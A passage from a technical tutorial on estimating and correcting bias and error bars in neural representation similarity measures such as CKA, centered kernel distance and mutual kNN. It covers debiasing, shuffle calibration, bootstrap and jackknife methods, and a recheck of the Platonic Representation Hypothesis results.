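If the sentences are independent and the analyst has recorded every neuron, each of the three estimates is unbiased. Their ratio is still slightly biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is usually small with 1,000 sentences. For unrelated layers, the score scatters around zero, so about half of the results are negative. The analyst should keep the negative scores, because replacing them with zero would make the average positive again.

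The correction is not new, but papers still report biased CKA, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They focus on comparisons between networks and brains, where the data typically have many more columns than rows, which makes the chance score large. They recommend debiasing CKA and checking each score against random and shuffled data.

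Debiasing helps much less with the analyst's own 2,000 sentences, because they come from only 200 templates. Pairing two sentences from the same template is nearly the same as pairing a sentence with itself. In the extreme case, all ten sentences from a template would have identical activations. The plug-in score for two unrelated layers of 768 neurons would then be 768/(200 + 768), or 0.79, as if she had only 200 sentences. Debiased CKA would still be about 0.78, because the estimator drops the 2,000 pairs on the diagonal but keeps 18,000 other same-template pairs that inflate the score just as much.

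She can fix this by computing the three estimates on one sentence from each template, which gives 200 independent inputs. She can do this ten times with different sentences, average each estimate over the ten sets, and then take the ratio. This is better than averaging ten ratios, because noise in the estimates biases each ratio.

### When the neurons are a sample too

The electrodes in a brain recording pick up a small share of the neurons in a region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA is too low when so few neurons are sampled, sometimes by a lot.

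The cause is again self-pairing, this time of neurons. In the form of CKA that compares neurons, the denominator averages the squared covariance over all pairs of neurons within one system, including each neuron with itself. These self-pairs make the denominator too large, but they don't affect the numerator, which pairs neurons from one system with neurons from the other.

Suppose two laboratories each record 200 neurons from brain regions with exactly the same representation, so the true CKA is 1, and the participation ratio is 300. If every neuron has variance 1, the squared covariance between two different neurons averages 1/300. For a neuron with itself it is 1. Over all pairs among q neurons the average is

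$$\frac{1}{q}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{q}\Big)\frac{1}{\gamma}=\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{q}\Big)$$

and in the numerator it is just 1/γ. The expected score is therefore about 1/(1 + 299/200), or 0.40. For two systems in general, the formula of Chun and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CKA}_{S}\big]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{q_X}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q_Y}\Big)}}$$

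The number of inputs doesn't appear in it, so showing the animals more images wouldn't help. To get within 5% of the true value, each laboratory would need about 5,700 neurons.

Their remedy is to skip the neuron self-pairs as well. Write x_α for the column of activations of neuron α. The corrected self-term is

$$\hat H_C(X)=\frac{1}{q(q-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\hat H\big(x_\alpha x_\alpha^{\mathsf T},\,x_\beta x_\beta^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

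and it replaces the two estimates under the square root, with each table in the numerator divided by its number of neurons to match. The numerator otherwise stays as it was, provided that the two systems' neurons come from separate draws. If the same neurons are on both sides, as when someone compares two presentations of the same images to the same electrodes, the numerator needs the correction too.

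In simulations with 300-dimensional inputs and a true CKA of 1, this estimator recovered the true value even from few neurons. Chun and colleagues also tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in one region of one animal should give a CKA of about 1. The plug-in and debiased scores were well below that and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 with very few electrodes. In comparisons between networks and two of the higher visual areas, the plug-in and debiased scores still hadn't levelled off even with every available electrode.

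Murphy and colleagues noticed that debiased CKA is zero for two random matrices, whatever their number of columns. They concluded that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of neurons, and applied it to brain data for that reason. Chun and colleagues disagree, arguing that the zero comes from correcting for the sampling of inputs and that the result doesn't carry over to systems with a true CKA above zero. The formula above supports them, because it multiplies the true value by a factor, and a true value of zero stays zero whatever the factor is.

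The same score can need correcting up or down, depending on what the neurons represent. Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,000 inputs and 768 neurons, have a plug-in score of 0.43. If those neurons are the whole of each system, the correct score is 0. But Xiong and colleagues work through a case in which the neurons are a sample from an unlimited supply, and the full supply would represent every input as equally different from every other. The two complete systems would then have identical tables of similarities between these inputs, so the correct score would be 1. The analyst can't determine from the data which case applies, so she has to decide whether to treat her neurons as the whole system or as a sample from a larger one.

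For an artificial network, it is usually easy to tell whether the measured neurons are a sample from a larger set. If a researcher can read all 768 neurons in a layer, they are not a sample, and Chun and colleagues treat such a layer as fully observed. Her neurons would be a sample if she had kept only a random 200 of them to save disk space, or had stored a random projection of the layer onto 200 dimensions. They might also be a sample if her claim were about what a network of this type would do at unlimited width.

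Correcting for neuron sampling can badly distort the score if the data already include every neuron in the layer. Suppose a complete layer has 768 uncorrelated neurons. All of its covariance then comes from pairing each neuron with itself. The correction skips these self-pairs, so the estimate in the denominator scatters around zero and the score could take almost any value.

### The centered kernel distance

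Both corrected versions of CKA divide one estimate by others, which brings some bias back. Xiong and colleagues therefore study a distance that needs no division. Let k(u, u′) be the product of a neuron's centred activations for inputs u and u′, averaged over all the neurons of one system, and let h(u, u′) be the same for the other. The squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is the average squared difference between the two over independent pairs of inputs:

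$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(k(u,u')-h(u,u'))^2\big]$$

Multiplying out the square gives two self-terms and a cross-term, so the estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}{}^2=\hat H_C(X)+\hat H_C(Y)-2\hat H(K,L)$$

where K and L are again divided by the number of neurons. Each part is unbiased and a sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased, so the whole is too. An analyst who has read every neuron can use Ĥ(K, K) and Ĥ(L, L) for the self-terms instead. The distance itself, without the square, doesn't have this guarantee.

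No cleverer formula could do the same for CKA. In the proof by Xiong and colleagues, all the neurons of one system respond in the same way. In the other system a share p of the neurons respond in that way, and the rest respond in a second way uncorrelated with the first. The true CKA is then

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}$$

The analyst sees q neurons from the second system, and the probability of each possible count of the two types is a polynomial in p. The expected value of any estimator is therefore also a polynomial in p. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in p, so no estimator of it can be unbiased over any range of p. The squared Procrustes distance is the squared distance left between two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other. In this example it equals 2 − 2√p, which isn't a polynomial either, so it also has no unbiased estimator.

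That proof is about sampling neurons, but a version of it also works when we have all the neurons and sample only inputs. In the earlier toy example, two encoders shared a sentence-length neuron with variance v, and their CKA was v²/(v² + 1). Suppose a share p of sentences are unusually long or short, coded as 1 or −1 equally often, and the rest are coded as 0. Then v = p, and the target is p²/(p² + 1). The probability of any particular sample of n sentences is again a polynomial in p, but the target is not a polynomial.

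CKD depends on the scale of the activations, a drawback that CKA was designed to avoid. If one layer's activations are exactly double another's, their CKA is 1, but their squared CKD is nine times the smaller layer's self-term. Activations often grow from layer to layer, so a large distance may reflect only that growth. The analyst could rescale the layers first, but estimating the scale from the same sentences would make the distance estimate biased.

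CKD measures how much two encoders differ, while CKA measures how much they differ relative to everything they represent. For the two toy encoders, the squared CKD is 0.5 whatever the value of v, because the shared neuron cancels in the difference. It would have stayed at 0.5 when sentence lengths became less varied, although CKA fell from 0.99 to 0.5. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is the better measure, only that its errors are easier to analyse.

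Estimates of squared CKD can be negative, and a set of them can violate the triangle inequality (the direct distance between two systems can exceed the distance through a third). To compare many systems, the analyst can put the Ĥ estimates for all pairs into one matrix, with the self-terms on the diagonal, and set its negative eigenvalues to zero. Distances computed from the corrected matrix are never negative and satisfy the triangle inequality. The matrix's total squared error is never larger than before the correction, but its individual entries are no longer unbiased.

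### Calibrating a score against shuffled inputs

Each of these corrections had to be derived separately, and many metrics don't have a correction. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a method that works for any similarity metric. The method measures the chance score by breaking the pairing between the two representations.

1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that sentence 1 in the first network is paired with, say, sentence 640 in the second. Compute the score again, repeating every step of the analysis, including any fitting of projections.
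3. Repeat step 2 with new shuffles, perhaps 200 times.
4. Put the observed score and the 200 shuffled scores in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as the critical value τ. This corresponds to a significance level of 5%.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the observed one, add 1, and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
6. Rescale the observed score, so that τ becomes 0 and the metric's maximum stays where it was.

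For a metric with a maximum of 1, the rescaled score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

In the earlier example, with 1,000 sentences, 768 equally varying neurons per layer and a true CKA of 0.30, the plug-in score was 0.604. The shuffled scores would average 0.434, with a standard deviation of less than 0.001, so τ would be about 0.436. The calibrated score is then (0.604 − 0.436)/(1 − 0.436), or 0.30.

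This matches the true value because, when two layers have the same participation ratio, subtracting the average chance score from the earlier plug-in formula and rescaling gives exactly ρ. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that calibration closely matches the analytical corrections for CKA. The match is worse when the layers' participation ratios differ a lot. With ratios of 768 and 50 and 1,000 sentences, a true CKA of 0.20 would come out as about 0.17.

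In simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, the raw scores of unrelated representations rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. This also held for heavy-tailed noise. The test falsely identified unrelated representations as similar in at most 5% of cases, as intended.

A low p-value does not mean that two representations are very similar. In the example, a plug-in score of 0.44 would give the lowest possible p-value, 1/201, but a calibrated score of only 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the two representations are unrelated, which is false for any two text encoders that both represent sentence length. Rejecting it is expected for networks trained on similar data, so the size of the calibrated score matters more.

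For mutual kNN, the average chance score is k/(n − 1), so an analyst can calculate it without shuffling. By chance, each of the other n − 1 inputs is equally likely to be among an input's k neighbours, regardless of the width of the layers. If k and n are fixed, the average chance score is therefore the same for narrow and wide networks, which isn't true of CKA. Shuffling is still useful for finding the critical value.

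### Calibrating the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of exceeding its critical value, the chance of at least one pair exceeding it would be more than 99.9%.

The calibration has to account for this search. For each shuffle, the analyst applies the same reordering of sentences to every layer of the second network, computes all 144 scores and keeps only the highest. She then follows the steps above with these 200 maxima in place of the shuffled scores, and compares her observed maximum with them. Using one reordering for all layers preserves the correlations between layers, much as sharing one resample did for probing curves. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the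 maximum doesn't work. In simulations with up to 128 layers per network, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that maxima computed this way still rose with depth, while calibrating the maximum itself kept it flat.

For CKA, the search affects the p-value more than it affects the size of the score. The shuffled scores in the example vary so little that the highest of 144 independent ones would exceed their average by only about 0.002. Differences in the chance score between layers are a bigger problem. Suppose one pair of layers has a chance score of 0.43, and another has a chance score of 0.05 but reaches 0.35 because its layers are really similar. The first pair has the higher plug-in score and also sets the critical value, so the procedure would miss the second pair. Using debiased CKA in the procedure avoids this, because every pair then has a chance score near zero.

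### What shuffling assumes

The guarantee on false positives requires exchangeability, which means that if the two representations are unrelated, reordering the inputs of one must not change the joint distribution of the data. This condition holds for independent sentences but not for sentences from shared templates.

In the extreme case of ten identical copies per template, two unrelated layers had a plug-in CKA of 0.79. Shuffling all 2,000 sentences freely breaks up the templates, and the shuffled scores averaged only 0.08. An analyst who compared 0.79 with this baseline would wrongly conclude that the layers are strongly related, when they share only the tendency to represent copies of a sentence similarly.

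Mutual kNN is just as vulnerable to sentences that share a template. Suppose each template produces ten sentences, and each sentence's nine nearest neighbours in both networks are the other nine from its template. With k = 10, the score is then at least 0.90, even if the networks disagree completely about which templates are alike. The formula for the chance score gives 0.005.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that grouped data require restricted permutations, which preserve the dependence within groups. Here the analyst would shuffle whole templates, pairing the ten sentences of one template in the first network with the ten sentences of another in the second. The shuffled scores would then average about 0.79 for CKA and 0.90 for mutual kNN, and the apparent similarity would disappear. If templates differ in size, she can swap only those with the same number of sentences,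 unless she first trims them all to one size. For mutual kNN, she can also exclude neighbours from the same template before counting the shared ones.

Xiong and colleagues make a more general objection to null baselines. They grant that these baselines have exposed overconfident claims of similarity, but argue that finding an empirical zero point doesn't correct for biased sampling of inputs or neurons. For the two laboratories with 200 neurons each, shuffled scores would be close to zero with a very large number of images, so calibration would barely change the score of 0.40, even though the true value is 1. Shuffling estimates the score expected when there is no relationship, which is little help in working out how far sampling has distorted a relationship that exists.

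The objection is weaker for comparisons of complete layers of artificial networks, because only the inputs are a sample and the distortion left by calibration is fairly small, such as a score of 0.17 for a true value of 0.20. Debiased CKA wouldn't have that distortion, so calibration is most useful for maxima and for metrics with no correction of their own.

### Choosing a correction

All of these options need independent inputs, or an adjustment for templates like the ones above.

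| Question | Method | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are two complete layers? | Debiased CKA with the Song estimator | A small bias from the ratio |
| How similar are two systems, judging from some of their neurons? | CKA with the Chun estimator | A small bias from the ratio, larger with few neurons |
| How far apart are two representations, if scale counts? | The unbiased estimator of squared CKD | Nothing on average, but differences in scale can dominate |
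| Are two representations related at all? | p-value from shuffled inputs | Trivial relationships also count |
| Is the best-matching pair of layers more alike than chance? | Shuffled maxima, with debiased CKA as the metric | Bias from sampled neurons |
| Do two networks agree on which inputs are close neighbours? | Mutual kNN, calibrated by shuffling | Dependence on k and n when the networks do agree |

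Readers of published work often have only a plug-in CKA, but they can still roughly bound the debiased value if they know the number of inputs, n, and the number of neurons, d. The participation ratio can't exceed the number of neurons, so for two complete layers of equal width the chance score is at most about d/(n + d). If the two layers have similar participation ratios, a published score of 0.60 from 1,000 independent inputs and 768 neurons could correspond to a debiased value from about 0.29, if all directions vary equally, to nearly 0.60, if a few directions dominate. With 50,000 inputs, the same score would correspond to a debiased value of at least 0.59, so the correction would hardly matter.

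## Putting error bars on a similarity score

Debiased CKA removes nearly all of the upward bias, but a single estimate can still miss the population value because the analyst happened to draw unusual sentences. She measured this kind of error with a bootstrap for probing curves, but the same bootstrap fails for CKA, RSA and mutual kNN. These metrics compare sentences with each other, and the bootstrap draws some sentences more than once. Two copies of a sentence are identical in both networks, so every pair of copies counts as agreement.

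### How copies undo the debiasing of CKA

Suppose an analyst compares two unrelated layers, each with 768 equally varying neurons, on n = 1,000 independent sentences. If the analyst resamples 1,000 sentences with replacement, any two draws have a 1/n chance of picking the same sentence. The resample contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different draws, so on average n − 1 = 999 of them match a sentence with its own copy. The debiased estimator drops the 1,000 self-pairs on the diagonal, but it keeps these 999 equivalent pairs because they are off the diagonal.

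Each pair of copies adds about d² to the numerator, just as a self-pair would. Averaged over all off-diagonal pairs, that is d²/n in the numerator and d²/n + d in the denominator, so the resampled score is about

$$\frac{d^2/n}{d^2/n+d}=\frac{d}{n+d}=\frac{768}{1768}\approx 0.43$$

For unrelated layers, the debiased CKA score on the original sentences is close to zero, but its bootstrap resamples average 0.43, the same as the plug-in score on the original sentences. If the true CKA is 0.30, the resamples average about 0.60, so a percentile interval would lie far above the estimate it is meant to surround. Bootstrapping the plug-in score counts the self-similarity twice, which raises the score for unrelated layers from 0.43 to 0.61.

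Subtracting the shift afterwards doesn't fix the error bar, because duplicate sentences also shrink the differences between scores. In this example, two true scores that differ by 0.10 differ by only about 0.06 after resampling. Drawing fewer sentences in each resample doesn't reduce the shift, since any two draws still have a 1/n chance of being the same sentence.

### Mutual kNN and RSA

A sentence in a resample has one other copy on average. *Is Bootstrap Really Helpful in Point Process Statistics?*, which bootstraps sums over pairs of points, notes that the number of times each point appears is close to a Poisson variable with mean 1 when n is large. For mutual kNN, a copy is at distance zero in both networks, so it always takes one of the k places and always counts as shared. With k = 10, about one neighbour in ten is a copy, and the other nine agree as often as before. A score of 0.10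 therefore becomes about

$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{9}{10}\times 0.10=0.19$$

For two unrelated networks and 1,000 sentences, the score rises from 0.01 to about 0.11.

RSA has no chance score on the original data, but the bootstrap gives it one. With 40 stimuli, one pair in 40 in a resample consists of copies, and both distance tables have a zero there. Suppose the other distances average five times their standard deviation in both tables, and the tables are unrelated. The zeros then produce a Pearson correlation of

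$$\frac{5^2/40}{1+5^2/40}\approx 0.38$$

*Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data (2020)* shows that the ordinary bootstrap is also biased for a rank-based measure of dependence between two variables, even with unlimited data. The bootstrap repeats some data points, which creates ties in the ranks. Sampling without replacement avoids these ties.

### Excluding copies, subsampling and the jackknife

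The first remedy keeps the bootstrap and leaves out the pairs that cause the problem.

1. Draw n sentences with replacement, and record which original sentence each draw came from.
2. Subtract each neuron's mean, then build the tables K and L for the resample.
3. Set an entry to zero in both tables whenever its two sentences have the same original. This covers the diagonal and all the copies.
4. Compute the three debiased estimates from these tables and take their ratio.
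5. Repeat 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

Step 2 matters because the extra zeros stop the debiased formula from cancelling a large mean. For mutual kNN, the analyst removes a sentence's own copies before finding its neighbours. If the sentences come from templates, she draws whole templates and sets the entry to zero for every pair of sentences from the same original template.

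The second remedy is subsampling.

1. Draw half of the templates without replacement.
2. Compute the debiased score on them.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the standard deviation.
4. For a fraction other than half, multiply by √(b/(n − b)), where b is the number of templates drawn out of n.

*Subsampling bootstrap of count features of networks (2013)* similarly uses subsampling to estimate the variance of another statistic built from groups of items, counts of small subgraphs. The rescaling factor depends on how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. *Optimal Subsampling Bootstrap for Massive Data (2023)* makes the same point about small resamples drawn with replacement. The error of debiased CKA usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but for unrelated layers it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the right factor becomes b/√(n² − b²). At half the data that factor is 0.58, so the uncorrected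 spread would be about 1.7 times too large.

Subsampling also changes any score that depends on the sample size n. The plug-in CKA of two unrelated layers rises from 0.43 to 0.61 when the analyst halves the data, so she should use the debiased version. For mutual kNN, she should halve k along with the data to keep the chance score at about 0.01.

Subset size can matter more for some versions of a metric than others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets (2024)* resampled ImageNet 500 times to check how stable CKA between models was. It used 10,000 images per sample for linear CKA and 30,000 for a local version, in which the similarity between two images falls off quickly with distance. The local version was more sensitive to which images were sampled. It should also be more vulnerable to copies, because an image and its copy have the maximum similarity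 while most other pairs have almost none.

The jackknife avoids both copies and the choice of b.

1. Leave out one template and compute the score from the remaining n − 1.
2. Do this once for every template.
3. Call the results θ₍₁₎ to θ₍ₙ₎ and their mean θ̄, and compute

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\theta_{(i)}-\bar\theta\big)^2}$$

The leave-one-out scores are nearly equal because any two of them share all but two templates, and the factor in front scales up their small spread to compensate. With 200 templates, leave-one-out scores with a standard deviation of 0.0021 give a standard error of about 0.030. For independent units, the jackknife variance is on average at least as large as the true variance of a score computed from n − 1 units, so it tends to overestimate the variance rather than underestimate it.

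The jackknife is probably the best default for one debiased CKA or RSA score. It needs only 200 recomputations here, and rerunning it gives the same answer. It doesn't suit the highest score among many layer pairs, because leaving out a single template rarely changes which pair scores highest. For that maximum, the analyst can use the bootstrap without copies or subsampling.

### Comparing two scores on the same inputs

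Suppose the analyst wants to know whether layer 8 of her encoder is more like layer 8 of network B or of network C. On her templates, debiased CKA is 0.62 for B and 0.58 for C, with jackknife standard errors of 0.030 and 0.032 (invented numbers). If she treated the two scores as independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.044 and an interval from −0.05 to 0.13.

As with the probes on layers 7 and 9, she should pair the scores. She leaves out the same template from both comparisons, subtracts one score from the other, and applies the jackknife formula to the 200 differences. If the leave-one-out scores have a correlation of 0.9, this gives

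$$\sqrt{0.030^2+0.032^2-2\times0.9\times0.030\times0.032}=0.014$$

The interval is now 0.01 to 0.07, so she can conclude that B is closer on this population. She couldn't conclude this from plug-in scores, which might be higher for B just because its activations are spread over more directions.

### When the networks are a sample too

The comparison above applies only to the specific networks B and C. A claim about two *kinds* of network needs several trained copies of each, which makes the copies a second sample in addition to the inputs. Neuroscientists have the same problem because they sample people or animals as well as stimuli, and Schütt and colleagues show how to handle it for RSA in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. They score each candidate model by how well its distance table predicts the table measured in each subject, then compare the models' scores. In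 the table below, "conditions" are the stimuli, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent for artificial networks.

| The claim extends to | Method | Equivalent for networks |
|---|---|---|
| New measurements of the same subjects and conditions | t-test or rank-sum test on separate parts of the data | None, if the network gives the same output every time |
| New subjects, same conditions | t-test or rank-sum test across subjects | New training seeds, same inputs |
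| New conditions, same subjects | Bootstrap of the conditions | New inputs, same networks |
| New subjects and new conditions | Corrected bootstrap of both | New seeds and new inputs |

Some claims don't need the wider methods. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that tested all five fingers, so there were no untested fingers to generalise to.

When a condition appears more than once in a resample, they exclude its distance to itself, because every model would correctly predict that this distance is zero. They keep distances between different conditions, however often each condition appears.

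Resampling two factors at once has another problem. Part of the variation belongs to a particular subject seeing a particular condition, and Schütt and colleagues group this with measurement noise. The naive bootstrap, which draws both subjects and conditions with replacement, counts that part three times. To see why, let w be the number of times a subject appears in a resample and v the number of times a condition appears. Each has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so the average of w² is 2, and so is the average of v². The measurement for that subject and condition enters the total wv times, and

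$$\mathrm{Var}(wv)=\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]-1\approx 2\times2-1=3$$

Resampling only one factor counts the noise once. Schütt and colleagues therefore run all three bootstraps and combine their variances:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}}=2\big(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{conditions}}\big)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose the true variances, in units of 0.0001, are 4 for subjects, 9 for conditions and 2 for noise, for a total of 15. Bootstrapping subjects alone gives 6, bootstrapping conditions alone gives 11, and the naive bootstrap of both gives 19. The corrected value is 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15. Because chance variation could make the corrected value negative, it is clipped to be no lower than either single-factor estimate and no higher than the naive one. With few subjects or conditions, the formula also needs multipliers of the form N/(N − 1).

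They point out that the triple counting isn't specific to RSA. It should also make the intervals somewhat too wide in the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues, which resamples pretraining seeds and test items together. Variation specific to a pair of inputs is overcounted in the same way when only inputs are resampled, because each pair is weighted by the product of the number of times each input was drawn. This probably explains why the bootstrap of conditions was too cautious in the simulations below when there were few conditions.

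For the final test, Schütt and colleagues prefer a t-test based on the bootstrap variance over a test based on percentiles of the resamples. If five subjects all have positive scores, every resampled average is also positive, so the result would be significant at any level under a percentile test. The t-test has one fewer degree of freedom than there are subjects or conditions, whichever number is smaller, so a study with three training seeds and thousands of inputs would have two degrees of freedom.

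### What the simulations found

In one simulation, two models were equally good on a pool of 1,000 conditions, and each experiment used a smaller random set of them. When tests treated only the subjects as random, the rate of false positives, where one model was wrongly found to be better, grew with the number of subjects and reached 60% at 40 subjects. Every subject saw the same conditions, so if those conditions happened to favour one model, averaging over more subjects shrank the error bar around the wrong answer. All the bootstraps that resampled conditions kept the false-positive rate below the intended 5%, although the naive bootstrap that resampled both subjects and conditions was extremely conservative.

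The same mistake is easy to make with networks. If an analyst trains 40 copies of a network, scores them all on the same 50 sentences, and plots the standard error across copies, the error bars don't include the variation that comes from the choice of sentences.

In a more realistic simulation, Schütt and colleagues generated artificial brain scans from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and tested whether the analysis could identify that layer. They simulated 100 datasets per setting and compared the bootstrap's estimate of the standard deviation with the true value. When they resampled conditions, the estimate was accurate with about 40 or more conditions and too large with fewer. When they resampled subjects, it was accurate with about 20 or more subjects and too small with fewer. When they resampled both, the corrected bootstrap was much closer to the truth than the naive one,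 and a wrong layer scored significantly higher than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. Resampling real recordings from mouse visual cortex also gave correct variances with 40 or more stimuli.

The tense analyst's 200 templates are well above the 40 conditions that the bootstrap needed.

### Learned projections inside a bootstrap

Some comparisons have a fitting step. CCA learns projections, and Schütt and colleagues allow models with adjustable parameters, such as a weight for each feature. They cross-validate these models inside every bootstrap resample, fitting on some subjects and conditions and scoring on others. As with probes, all copies of an input should go into the same fold.

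Cross-validation adds random variation because the score depends on how the conditions are split into folds. The effect is strong in RSA, which uses only the distances between conditions in the same test fold. With 40 conditions in five folds, 140 of the 780 pairs count towards the score.

Running every possible division would remove this variation but take far too long. Schütt and colleagues instead run two random divisions per resample. Let s₁² be the variance across resamples when they use one division, and s₂² the variance when they average two. Averaging halves the part that comes from the divisions, so the variance without it is

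$$2s_2^2-s_1^2$$

For example, if s₁² is 25 and s₂² is 20, the divisions account for 10 and the corrected variance is 15. They found that extra bootstrap resamples are a better use of spare computing time than extra divisions. An analyst can use the same correction for held-out CCA.

### How fast the error of CKD falls

For the centered kernel distance, Xiong and colleagues derive a limit on the variance in advance, without resampling. Let M be the number of inputs and N_X and N_Y the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems, and write

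$$\epsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

The variance of the unbiased estimate of squared CKD is then at most

$$16\,m_4\,\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+65{,}536\,m_4^2\,\epsilon^2$$

where m₄ limits the average fourth power of a neuron's deviation from its own mean. It is at most 1 if all activations lie between 0 and 1.

With 1,000 inputs and 768 neurons from each system, ε is 0.0036. If m₄ is 1, the second term alone is 0.85, which allows a standard deviation of 0.92. But squared CKD can't exceed 0.125 for activations between 0 and 1, so this limit is too loose to show how large the error is. Xiong and colleagues didn't try to make the constants tight, and they expect the best ones to be much smaller. They recommend a bootstrap for actual error bars.

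The dependence on ε is more useful, particularly for planning an experiment. With 1,000 images and 100 neurons from each of two brains, ε is 0.021. Showing 10,000 images reduces it by only 4%, to 0.0201, while recording 200 neurons from each brain nearly halves it, to 0.011. The paper therefore recommends using about as many inputs as neurons, unless one costs much more than the other. For complete layers of an artificial network, only the number of inputs affects ε.

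The complexity of the inputs doesn't appear in ε, so estimating this distance doesn't have to get rapidly harder as the images vary in more ways, unlike estimating one neuron's response to every possible image. In experiments with trained image classifiers, the variance fell at a similar rate on ImageNet and on images unlike the training data. These results don't apply to CKA, whose variance depended on M and N very differently across experiments.

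Xiong and colleagues advise bootstrapping CKD by resampling inputs and neurons together. The analyst draws one set of inputs for both systems and a separate set of neurons for each. Here too, she has to exclude pairs that consist of two copies of the same input or the same neuron. If the layers are complete, she resamples only the inputs.

They warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the distance is at or near zero. The first term of the variance then vanishes, and the remaining error comes from chance coincidences between pairs of inputs or neurons. This error has a different distribution, which the ordinary bootstrap doesn't reproduce. To test whether the distance is exactly zero, they suggest a permutation test or a wild bootstrap, which multiplies terms by random weights instead of redrawing the data.

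One way to test whether two systems are identical is to pool their neurons and randomly reassign them to the two systems. Shuffling the inputs would be the wrong permutation for this test because it simulates two unrelated systems. Pooling assumes that the neurons are interchangeable if the distance is zero, which is reasonable for two recordings from the same brain region. The assumption can fail for two layers that differ by a rotation, because their distance is zero even though their individual neurons differ.

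An error bar on any of these scores is also valid only if the sampling was unbiased. *Contravariance Theory (2026)* shows that the error in CKA shrinks as the sample grows if neurons are sampled uniformly, but that biased sampling makes the score converge to a different value. Sampling can be biased, for example, when electrodes are clustered in one part of a brain region where neurons respond to similar things. Repeating the recordings reduces noise but can't recover neurons that the electrodes never reached.

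### A layer-by-layer map

Researchers often plot the similarity of every layer in one network to every layer in another as a coloured grid. For two 12-layer networks, the grid has 144 cells, and it usually doesn't show how uncertain each score is.

1. Compute debiased CKA for all 144 pairs of layers.
2. Draw templates with replacement and use the same draw for every layer of both networks. Exclude pairs of sentences from the same original template, and recompute all 144 scores.
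3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the standard deviation of each cell.
4. Publish the standard deviations as a second grid beside the first.
5. Turn any pattern she wants to describe into a single number, and compute it in every resample.

Step 5 matters most, because people read these grids for patterns more than for single cells. If she wants to claim that matching layers are the most alike, she can subtract the average of the 132 other cells from the average of the 12 on the diagonal and compute an interval for the difference. Because the cells share sentences and layers, their individual error bars could make the difference seem more or less certain than it is.

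If she wants to single out particular cells after looking at the grid, she needs intervals that hold for all 144 at once. The simultaneous band used for probing curves provides them. It would extend 3.6 standard deviations on either side of each score if the cells were independent, but somewhat less in practice because real cells are correlated.

CKD allows a different kind of map, in which each layer or network is a point. The analyst corrects the matrix of estimates by setting its negative eigenvalues to zero, then multiplies each remaining eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue to get the points' coordinates. The distances between the points match the corrected CKD values exactly. Xiong and colleagues drew such a map for four image classifiers and six recordings, from three visual areas in each of two monkeys, with an ellipse around each system showing how far its position moved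 between subsamples. With few images and neurons, the ellipses were large, and a researcher could easily have taken two different systems for equivalent. CKD also ranked all the pairs by distance more accurately than CKA, especially when the samples were small.

Overlapping ellipses don't show that two systems are the same. The systems share images, so their points can move together from one subsample to the next while staying well apart. The plot also shows only two of the dimensions. The analyst should check the interval for the distance between the two systems before calling them equivalent.

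## Whether similarity findings survive larger and different datasets

Huh and colleagues claim that networks are converging on a shared representation as they improve, a claim much broader than the data they tested. Other researchers have since repeated their comparison of image and language models with corrected scores and with up to 15 million items, so the comparison is a good case for seeing how well a finding from one dataset generalizes.

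### The original evidence and its calibration

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images and text. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, treating each image and its caption as one item. They computed mutual kNN with k = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. The score was higher for language models that predicted text better. They chose mutual kNN partly because CKA showed only a weak trend.

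*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats this on 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, with 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. It calibrates each score against shuffled captions, and the calibration covers the search for the best layers. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Metric | Before calibration | After calibration |
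|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

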